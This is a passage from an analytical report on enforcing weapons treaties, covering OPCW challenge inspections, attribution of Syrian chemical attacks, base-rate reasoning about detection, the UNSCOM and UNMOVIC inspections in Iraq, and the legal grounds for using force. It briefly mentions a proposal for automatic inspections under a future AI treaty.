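Making inspections easy to trigger is tolerable only if an innocent state can let inspectors in without giving away its secrets. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets rules for "managed access", under which the host must give the greatest access it can but may limit what inspectors see. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, so that a sample does not reveal a company's recipe. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors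 look in from the doorway.

British officials tested these rules in trial inspections of their own government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that inspectors could have some access to every building, however sensitive. He also found that when hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

The rules give a violator about five days to clean up a site. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then spend up to 108 hours on transport and negotiations over the perimeter before it must let the team inside. To limit what can be removed, within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country the host must begin recording vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may check departing vehicles, but not people or private passenger cars. These measures would probably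 catch someone moving tonnes of nerve agent, which also leaves residues that are hard to remove. They would do little against someone carrying out a hard disk, and the host's right to log off computers would keep inspectors from evidence stored on them.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating an alleged attack either. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

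The vote strongly favours the accuser, so it cannot be the explanation. Tucker points to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An accuser also risks its reputation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will present this as proof of innocence, even if it used its five days to hide evidence.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, points out that the OPCW cannot demand access to a suspected site on its own initiative. The IAEA's Director General has that power but has been reluctant to use it. FDD adds that an accused state can refuse entry, and that Russia or China could then veto action in the Security Council. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise observe that challenge inspections go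 unused when the violator has a great-power patron.

Governments have found alternatives to the challenge inspection procedure. The OPCW has sent improvised missions to Syria, Iraq, Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, under decisions of its members or other parts of the treaty. In several cases the host had asked for help with a poisoning on its own soil, so nobody had to compel it to grant access. This approach is flexible, but it is weakest in countries whose governments have something to hide, where challenge inspections are most needed. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued for making the first such request in Syria.

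Disuse has left practical gaps, even though staff still train for these inspections. The treaty requires members to name the airports and other entry points that inspectors may use, but 51 of the 193 had not done so by May 2025. More than half had sent no information about radio frequencies for the inspection team. Most inspectors can serve only seven years, so the organisation loses experience, though since late 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors.

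Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitoring data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Their proposal is for a future AI treaty, but it would suit any technology that leaves measurable traces. Automatic inspections would make the rate of false alarms much more important, because no diplomat would first decide whether a signal was too weak to act on.

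### Naming the perpetrators

For years the OPCW could not establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria, because its Fact-Finding Mission looked only at whether an attack had taken place. A joint mechanism with the UN named those responsible until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

At a special session on 27 June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast and received 77%. No member has a veto at the OPCW, so Russia could not block it.

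Syria and Russia call the resulting Investigation and Identification Team illegal. They are right that the states that joined the treaty in the 1990s did not expressly agree to an attribution team. But the treaty makes the conference of members responsible for reviewing compliance, which is hard to do without asking who used the weapons. The team also has narrow powers. It establishes facts and leaves findings of non-compliance to the OPCW's governing bodies and criminal guilt to the courts.

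The team began work in June 2019 and investigates only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission found certain or likely and on which the joint mechanism reached no conclusion. It chooses among these by their severity, the chemical involved and the quality of the evidence. It cannot compel anyone to give it information. The OPCW (2026) lists more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples for the team's fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team sent samples to several laboratories, hired specialists who had not worked on the incident before, and examined the suggestion that someone had staged the scene.

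The OPCW team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that person was responsible, which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard. The lowest of three standards at the International Criminal Court has the same name, which gives some idea of how demanding the team's standard is. Judges there need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The team's standard suits a body whose findings lead to further proceedings, but it would be much too low if those findings led directly to punishment.

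By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks. In the first, which the Arab affairs website Al-Bab (2020) described, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, two with the nerve agent sarin and one with chlorine dropped on a hospital. In later reports it blamed government forces for chlorine attacks at Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack at Marea.

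The first of these reports led OPCW members to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. They could lift this penalty if the finding proved wrong or the government changed, and a modest standard of proof is easier to accept when the penalty is reversible.

### The dispute over Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, about 43 people died and more than 500 were injured in Douma, then one of the last rebel-held towns near Damascus. Greengarden recounts that government helicopters had been circling and one dropped a gas cylinder onto the balcony of an apartment building. The Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds in March 2019 to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In January 2023 the attribution team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders.

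Critics of the OPCW say that its managers suppressed contrary evidence. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, a partisan account, sets out much of their case. It says that German experts whom the mission consulted doubted that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. An inspector, Brendan Whelan, included their assessment in a draft report in June 2018, and senior officials tried to replace the draft with a version that wrongly claimed evidence of a chemical attack. Whelan discovered this and protested, but the final report, issued after he had left, mentioned neither the consultation nor the Germans' opinion. Another employee, Ian Henderson, judged in an engineering assessment, later leaked, that the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

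Fernando Arias, then Director-General, replied in 2020 that the two men did not have all the evidence and that most of the mission's analysis took place after their involvement ended. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reported that in 2023 the OPCW defended its standard of proof as the usual one for international investigations. The attribution team had spent two years on the case, without cooperation from Syria or Russia, and found no concrete support for Syria's explanations.

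The critics' complaint about procedure is fair, but their complaint about the facts is weaker. A report that leaves out the contrary opinion of consulted experts is harder to trust, even if there were good reasons to reject that opinion. The test ban treaty allows inspectors to attach differing observations to their report. If the OPCW had published the dissent in 2019 and answered it point by point, outsiders could have judged both sides without relying on leaks. But poor handling of dissent doesn't show that the air force was innocent. The later investigation went well beyond the disputed drafts, and the evidence from other attacks fits its conclusion. At Kafr Zeita, too, the team found that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had dropped a yellow chlorine cylinder.

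Much more evidence became available after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. A member of the attribution team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, according to the OPCW (2026), and the Kafr Zeita investigation was the first in which a Syrian government cooperated. In July 2025 the Director-General said he had "no doubt" that Assad's officials had continuously tried to mislead the organisation about the extent of their programme (OPCW, 2025). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, but 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remained open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026).

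OPCW members restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. In October, Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reported that 18 suspects were in custody in Syria. Inspectors were still finding equipment in November that had probably been involved in making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

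Syria hid part of its arsenal for more than a decade while inspectors visited the country and its government denied it. This is a strong argument for making inspections easy to start. Investigators should check documents from the new authorities as carefully as Assad's denials, because the new authorities have an interest in blaming their predecessors and documents are easier to fabricate than bombs or chemical residues.

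### How much a positive test proves

Even a good detection method can be wrong about most of the sites it flags. Suppose a treaty organisation is watching 1,000 suspected sites, 10 of which are in violation. Its test, perhaps an analysis of satellite images, catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average, it would flag 9 violators and about 50 innocent sites.

The test flags 9 of the 10 violators and 5% of the 990 innocent sites, which is 49.5 on average. Of about 58 flagged sites, only 9, or 15%, are guilty. The share is this low because innocent sites outnumber violators by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate flags more innocent sites than guilty ones. An official who heard that the test was "90% accurate" might easily make the mistake of thinking that a flagged site was 90% likely to be guilty.

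A second test with the same error rates makes the result much more reliable, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. It flags 8.1 of the 9 remaining violators but only about 2.5 of the 49.5 remaining innocent sites, so about 77% of the sites flagged by both tests are violators.

| Evidence | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Guilty share of flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|
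| One test | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two independent tests | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Three independent tests | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Two tests that share half their false alarms | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |

The same result follows from odds. Before any test, the odds of guilt are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A violator is 18 times as likely as an innocent site to fail the test (90% divided by 5%), so each independent failure multiplies the odds by 18. One failure makes them 18 to 99, and two make them 324 to 99. The starting odds matter as much as the test. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were in violation instead of 10, a single failed test would make guilt 67% likely. Good reasons for suspecting a site are therefore valuable evidence, and testing every factory in a country will produce mostly false alarms.

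The bottom row of the table shows the results when the tests are not independent. Suppose two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant, so the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Two positive reports then make guilt only 25% likely. If the second agency has only the informant's story, its agreement adds no information, and the probability of guilt stays at 15%.

Intelligence agencies often rely on the same sources, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they do. Agencies trade reports and conceal where they came from, so one rumour can appear to be confirmed several times. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004) recounts that after UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, American agencies extrapolated from the old inspection data, and that when inspectors returned, they found nothing at the sites that intelligence had identified.

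Careful investigators face the same problem on a smaller scale. The OPCW's attribution team starts from the Fact-Finding Mission's findings and reuses some of its samples and witness statements. *SNHR Welcomes the Outcome of the Fifth Report* (2026), published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, describes the group as a primary source in all of the team's reports. Five reports that draw on one source are not five independent confirmations of it, though this doesn't make the group unreliable. The team's fresh laboratory analyses and new experts provide more independent confirmation than further documents from familiar sources would. Before governments vote on a violation, someone with access to the raw intelligence should trace each report to its origin and count the separate origins.

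### Why force needs stronger proof than inspection

In the example, inspecting all 58 or so flagged sites would be sensible. About 49 innocent operators would lose a few days and some privacy, and the visits would provide the second test. Bombing the same sites would destroy about 49 innocent plants to stop nine violators, and would probably destroy the evidence that could have shown which sites were in violation.

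Acting against a suspected site is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the site is guilty, *B* is the harm that acting would prevent if it is guilty, and *C* is the harm that acting would do if it is innocent. This means that *p* must be greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose that *B* is 20 units of harm. If inspecting an innocent site does 1 unit of harm, inspection is justified when *p* is above about 5%, and one failed test is enough. If striking an innocent site does 180 units of harm, because people die and a war may follow, a strike is justified only when *p* is above 90%. Two failed tests are not enough to reach that probability, but three independent ones are.

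Such a high standard also lets nearly three of the ten violators in the example escape, because they would pass at least one of the three tests. Supporters of early action will say this is intolerable for a technology that could kill millions, and the formula partly supports them. If *B* is 200 instead of 20, the threshold for a strike falls to 47%, and two failed tests would be enough.

But *B* should count only the harm that a strike would prevent beyond what the next best measure could. If inspectors can reach the site tomorrow, or the operator agrees to shut it down while they inspect it, a strike today gains very little. The argument for acting on weaker evidence holds only when there is no time for anything else, and an enforcement force's mandate should require those who want a strike to show that there isn't.

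Governments sometimes act before they have proof. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April 2018 in response to the Douma attack, a week before OPCW inspectors first reached the scene and nearly five years before the organisation named the air force as responsible. The Kafr Zeita finding took more than nine years. A force trying to stop an attack in preparation could not wait that long, so the body making the decision would need analysts with security clearance, laboratories on call and access to the raw intelligence before a crisis began. If it still could not reach the required probability in time, its mandate should allow it to seal or inspect the site but not to destroy it.

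## Keeping inspectors independent: the UN commissions in Iraq

Inspectors who need secret intelligence have to get it from governments, and those governments have their own uses for what inspectors see. This conflict of interest did great damage in Iraq, where the Security Council came closer than any other international body to disarming a country by compulsion. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and lost its credibility when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used it to spy. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had rules meant to prevent this. It inspected for less than four months before the 2003 invasion.

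### Sweeping powers and borrowed staff

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. UNSCOM would supervise this, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII, by 12 votes to 1, and the ceasefire took effect only when Iraq accepted the terms.

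A defeated state's acceptance adds little to the legitimacy of such terms. The better argument for them was that Iraq had just invaded a neighbour and had used chemical weapons in an earlier war. The Council's timetable was very optimistic. It allowed 45 days to draft a plan and another 45 for Iraq to hand over its weapons, but the work was still unfinished seven years later.

A May 1991 agreement allowed UNSCOM's inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any record, interview people and take samples out of the country, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). Iraq had no right to confine them to agreed points, as a state can under ordinary IAEA safeguards, or to keep them waiting for days, as a state can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But UNSCOM had no troops, so if Iraq refused entry, the chairman could only report the refusal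 to the Security Council.

UNSCOM reported directly to the Security Council. The Secretary-General formally appointed its chairman but did not supervise him. The chairman therefore had quick access to the only body that could put pressure on Iraq, and he depended on that body staying united. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who held the post until 1997, saw keeping the Council together as essential to the job.

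Some member states opposed paying for UNSCOM out of regular UN dues. Iraq was liable for the cost but refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms, so the commission relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. It had spent close to $120 million by October 1996, when Ekéus warned that it would have to start closing down in January. A fixed 0.8% share of Iraq's supervised oil sales then covered its costs.

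UNSCOM's reliance on governments for staff lasted longer. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (Buchanan and Krasno, 2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, including him, while the UN paid the secretaries and accountants. In 1998 governments had lent more than 40 of the 60 or so people in the New York office. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that the commission could not check these experts' backgrounds. Charles Duelfer, its American deputy chairman, thought the arrangement was unavoidable because "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts."

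Borrowing staff helped UNSCOM start work quickly. It carried out its first inspection in June 1991, about two months after the Council created it, although no international body had ever inspected for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles on such a scale. But UNMOVIC concedes that UNSCOM sometimes found it hard to show that borrowed staff answered only to the commission.

### What UNSCOM destroyed

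In 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the inspections for the Security Council. Its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999), credits UNSCOM with destroying or accounting for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. UNSCOM also supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, 600 tonnes of chemical agent and 4,000 tonnes of ingredients, and had Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, destroyed. The panel concluded that the bulk of the forbidden programmes was gone. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the review was partly a self-assessment, but later searches supported its conclusion.

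UNSCOM rarely did the demolition itself. It told Iraq to bring dynamite, bulldozers and workmen, and then watched the work. This worked well for weapons that Iraq admitted having. In March 1992, however, Iraq disclosed that it had hidden 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions from the inspectors and then destroyed them in secret. According to Buchanan, Iraqi officials would point to a heap of mangled metal and say it was 25 warheads, and inspectors would weigh it and look for serial numbers. The inspectors spent years on this and often could not confirm Iraq's claims.

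Iraq also obstructed the inspectors directly. In 1991 its soldiers fired shots to deter a nuclear team from photographing trucks, and it held another team in a car park for four days. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then led Ekéus to a large store of hidden documents on Kamel's farm and admitted that its biological programme had been much bigger than it had acknowledged.

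The Council's terms gave Iraq a weak incentive to confess. Resolution 687 kept the embargo on Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so any permanent member could prolong it by withholding agreement. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that disarmament alone would not be enough to end sanctions. UNMOVIC suggests that Iraq's leaders had come to expect no relief however much they cooperated, although their deception began well before Albright's speech.

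After the defection, UNSCOM set out to learn how Iraq hid its weapons and documents. The units that moved them, such as the Special Republican Guard, also protected Saddam Hussein. Ekéus realised that this could lead to trouble, because anything the inspectors learned about the concealment might also help a foreign government find and kill him.

### How American intelligence used the inspections

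Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October. Under threat of attack, it let the inspectors return in November but continued to obstruct them. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, reported in mid-December that Iraq was not cooperating fully, and withdrew his staff on 16 December. That day the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day campaign of air and missile strikes on Iraq. The Council had not voted for the attack. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and no UN weapons inspections took place there under the commission's mandate for almost four years.

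On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the bombing began, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work on Iraqi concealment to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets in December. American officials confirmed part of the story, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave Butler and Duelfer the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

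On 2 March the *Post* published a more serious report, summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, about a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about. According to the report, American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders, which had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. The *Post* relied on unnamed American officials, and the White House would not comment directly.

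Butler, Ekéus and Secretary-General Kofi Annan said they had not known about the second operation. Butler said publicly that he had not authorised any such use of the commission and that it would have been clearly wrong. He had already announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term. Buchanan did not know how much of the spying story was true, but he thought it was unfair to the thousands of people who had done dangerous work honestly.

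Even what Washington confirmed was damaging. American officials blamed Iraq because it used the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leader. This explains why the interceptions collected so much irrelevant material, but it does not justify letting a government that was planning to bomb Iraq sort and keep it. If the second report was accurate, Butler's denial clears him personally but also shows that he had little control over equipment in his own offices.

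The United States was not the only government with divided aims. Commission officials told Crossette that someone, apparently the Russians, had warned Iraq of inspections in advance until UNSCOM changed its procedures. Governments that lend staff to an inspectorate may use that access to collect secrets or to tip off those being inspected.

### What UNMOVIC changed

The Amorim panel recommended more intrusive inspections by a body with a clearer UN identity. The Council largely agreed in *Resolution 1284* (UN Security Council, 1999), which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The vote was 11 to none with four abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)*, 1999). France, Russia and China abstained, so UNMOVIC began without the active support of three permanent members. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute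 with North Korea, became UNMOVIC's chairman.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | Mostly the governments that lent them | The UN, with few exceptions |
| Intelligence from governments | Joint operations with some of them | One-way flow, through the chairman and one office |
| Equipment | Mostly lent, often with national crews | Mostly bought by the UN |
| Samples | Sometimes tested by one national laboratory; none shared with Iraq | At least two laboratories; one portion for Iraq |
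| Council's role | Broad policy | Approval of the chairman, organisational plan and work programme |

UN contracts were supposed to prevent divided loyalties by bringing inspectors under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars staff from taking instructions from governments, much as the IAEA Statute does. A chemist on a UN salary can still talk to old colleagues at a defence ministry, but the ministry can no longer recall her or stop her pay if she refuses to talk.

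The change deprived UNMOVIC of a good deal of experience. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new posts, according to the UN's organisational plan (2000). According to a policy forum report from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control specialists out altogether.

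Recruitment and training were also slow. UNMOVIC had almost three years for them only because Iraq refused to admit inspectors until November 2002. In that time it trained experts from more than 50 countries, whom it could call up on short UN contracts. A new inspection body should set up such a reserve before it has a country to inspect. Otherwise, in an emergency, it would have to borrow staff as UNSCOM did.

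The rule on intelligence allowed governments to give UNMOVIC information but not to receive any in return. Blix's staff could still ask governments to clarify a report or tell them what kind of information would help. The rule gave governments less reason to misuse the inspections, but also less reason to help with them. In March 2003 Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

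The one-way rule alone would not have stopped a technician from hiding an antenna in a relay station. Buying the equipment was probably better protection, because the UN could then choose who installed and maintained it. But UNMOVIC still relied on American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft for surveillance, and the governments flying them could presumably keep the pictures. A force that cannot afford its own aircraft will have the same problem, and should at least require the lender to disclose what it keeps.

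The College of Commissioners, sixteen experts who met at least every three months, was supposed to keep the chairman from making important decisions alone. It reviewed his reports before they went to the Council. Under Resolution 1284 the College could only advise, although *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the British inquiry into the Iraq war, describes it as controlling UNMOVIC. The Amorim panel had considered a stronger arrangement, in which a non-permanent member of the Council might preside and the commissioners might hear Iraq's complaints about inspections. Instead, Blix chaired the College, and neither the resolution nor his organisational plan gave it the task of hearing complaints.

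Closer supervision by the Council was meant to stop a chairman from drifting towards one government's policy, but it also gave Iraq's sympathisers on the Council more opportunities to slow him down. The Washington Institute complained that the emphasis had shifted from controlling Iraq to supervising the chairman. The complaint was fair, but so was the reason for closer supervision. The Council should approve an inspectorate's leader, budget and general plan. If it also had to approve individual visits, a member friendly to the country being inspected could warn it in advance.

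Resolution 1284 also tried to restore Iraq's incentive to cooperate. The Council intended to suspend most civilian sanctions, for renewable periods of 120 days, after Iraq had cooperated fully for 120 days under the new monitoring system. If the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA then reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council voted otherwise. One permanent member could therefore have brought them back by vetoing a further suspension. A single official's report would have been extremely powerful, and Iraq, which had no channel for complaints, could hardly have contested it. The Council never used this arrangement.

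### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

In November 2002, with American and British forces gathering nearby, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Inspectors returned on 27 November and left in March 2003. In that time, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them not previously inspected, and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

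UNMOVIC (2003) told the Security Council in February that it had carried out every inspection without notice, that Iraq had nearly always let its teams in promptly, and that it had seen no convincing evidence that inspection plans had leaked. Iraq was less helpful with witnesses. Inspectors asked to interview 54 scientists in private and were able to interview 14.

Inspectors found that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq destroyed 72 of the missiles under supervision. They also found 231 illegal missile engines and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

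On 7 March 2003 Blix said in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that Iraq had become more active since January, but that this was not the immediate cooperation the Council had demanded. He had found no evidence for intelligence claims about mobile weapons laboratories, though his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not … years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq continued to cooperate under pressure.

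The United States and Britain did not wait. The Secretary-General withdrew all UN staff from Iraq, and UNMOVIC suspended its inspections on 18 March (United Nations, 2003). The invasion began the next day. In June, Blix reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that inspectors had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes, apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile. He added that nobody should infer that weapons existed merely because records did not account for them.

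The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. Its final report, issued in 2004 under Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme that year and given up its biological weapons ambitions by the mid-1990s. Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart weapons work once sanctions ended. Troops later found several thousand chemical munitions made before 1991, many corroded, but no sign of new production.

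In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons were wrong. The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. American intelligence officers had not questioned him directly before the war. Documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forgeries, as the IAEA told the Council on the day Blix asked for more months of inspections. Inspectors had therefore refuted or cast doubt on important claims before the invasion, but the governments making those claims invaded anyway.

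It is hard to tell how much the reforms contributed to UNMOVIC's accuracy. The IAEA also got the nuclear question right without a comparable reorganisation, and access to the sites may have mattered more than who paid the inspectors. But the reforms did protect the findings, because Washington could not recall Blix's staff or stop their salaries when their reports weakened its case. The inspectors' independence helped other governments deny Washington the Council majority it wanted for war, but it gave those governments no way to make the United States and Britain wait.

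Defenders of the pressure on Iraq can point out that it got the inspectors in, and Blix himself said that the easier access might well be due to strong outside pressure. However, governments that mass an army to obtain inspections soon find it costly to keep the army waiting. Resolution 1441 set dates for Iraq's declaration, the start of inspections and an early report, but it did not guarantee the inspectors a minimum period to work. A better mandate would guarantee one, allow only the authorising body to shorten it, and settle how to pay for keeping troops nearby in the meantime. A powerful state could still break this rule, but it would find it harder to claim that the time had run out.

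UNMOVIC never resumed its inspections in Iraq, and the Council closed it in June 2007.

### The removal of José Bustani

Governments can also put pressure on the head of an inspection body. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW in 1997, and its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000 for a term lasting until 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of mismanaging money and staff and of taking ill-considered initiatives, including his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bustani believed his effort on Iraq was the real reason, because membership would have brought OPCW inspectors to Iraq and weakened the case for war.

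A motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The United States then called for a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excluded abstentions, so the votes of fewer than half the governments taking part were enough to remove him.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears IAEA employment disputes. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that member states could not end such an appointment at their discretion, because this would leave international officials open to political pressure. It said member states could dismiss the head of an organisation for grave misconduct, but only after he had a chance to defend himself before an independent and impartial body.

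The ruling did not require proof that Iraq was the motive. Some of the complaints about Bustani's management may have been justified, and members need a way to remove a bad director. The tribunal's conditions would give them one. The founding treaty of a new inspection body should include those conditions and a rule that the head keeps the post until the hearing is over. The tribunal awarded Bustani compensation for lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages, but by then the OPCW had a new Director-General and the invasion of Iraq had taken place. The award was against the OPCW rather than the United States, so the cost fell on the members' common budget.

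## Obtaining authority to use force, and reviewing its use

An inspection report does not give anyone the right to use force, even if it finds a serious violation. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it to maintain or restore peace (Brookings, 2007). A state can also consent to foreign troops on its own territory. An enforcement force needs one of these three grounds for every operation, and each has gaps.

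### Consent by treaty

Governments sometimes invite foreign soldiers in, as Mali invited French troops in 2013 to fight rebels. A treaty on a dangerous technology could similarly let an international force enter any member's territory and close a forbidden plant. Members would agree to this before anyone knew whose plant would be closed, which makes their consent much fairer than the consent Iraq gave after its defeat in 1991.

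Under the general law of treaties, an agreement binds only the states that have accepted it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. If the members of a new treaty voted to raid a laboratory in a country that had refused to sign, the vote would give them no right they did not already have.

A state can also consent to intervention in advance and then resist it. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi and warned that it might ask heads of state to send them without the government's agreement. Burundi's president threatened to fight them, and the next month the heads of state decided not to send them. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given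 years earlier is still valid if the current government resists, because no treaty can override the UN Charter's ban on force.

A member can also leave the treaty. The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice, which is shorter than most investigations. A treaty that relied on its members' consent to the use of force should require much longer notice and keep a departing state liable for violations it committed before leaving.

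### Security Council authorisation

The Security Council can bind states that never signed a technology treaty. Under Chapter VII, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions, or authorise force if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate. It need not try sanctions first, and the threat need not be imminent. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) reports that most authorities think international law permits preventive force only with the Council's authorisation.

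The Council usually authorises force by allowing states to use "all necessary means", as it did against Iraq in 1990. The phrase leaves many decisions to the states that do the fighting, and it sets no end date. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that the 1990 resolution still covered their invasion. A mandate for an enforcement force should specify the target, the purpose, an expiry date, and who decides whether the conditions for using force have been met.

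The Council has also made general rules about technology. In April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution requires every state to refrain from helping non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such activity at home, and to control the related materials in its plants, at its borders and in its exports. Most Council resolutions deal with a particular crisis, but this one works more like a treaty that took effect without ratification by national parliaments.

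Several governments, including India's and Pakistan's, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for all the others. The Council's defenders replied that negotiating a treaty would take years and that smugglers would move to whichever countries stayed out. Both points are fair. The Council could ban another dangerous technology just as quickly if nine members agreed and no permanent member vetoed it. But Resolution 1540 is a weak precedent for enforcement. It created a committee to receive reports from states and arrange help for those states, but provided no inspectors or authority to use force. It also did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals.

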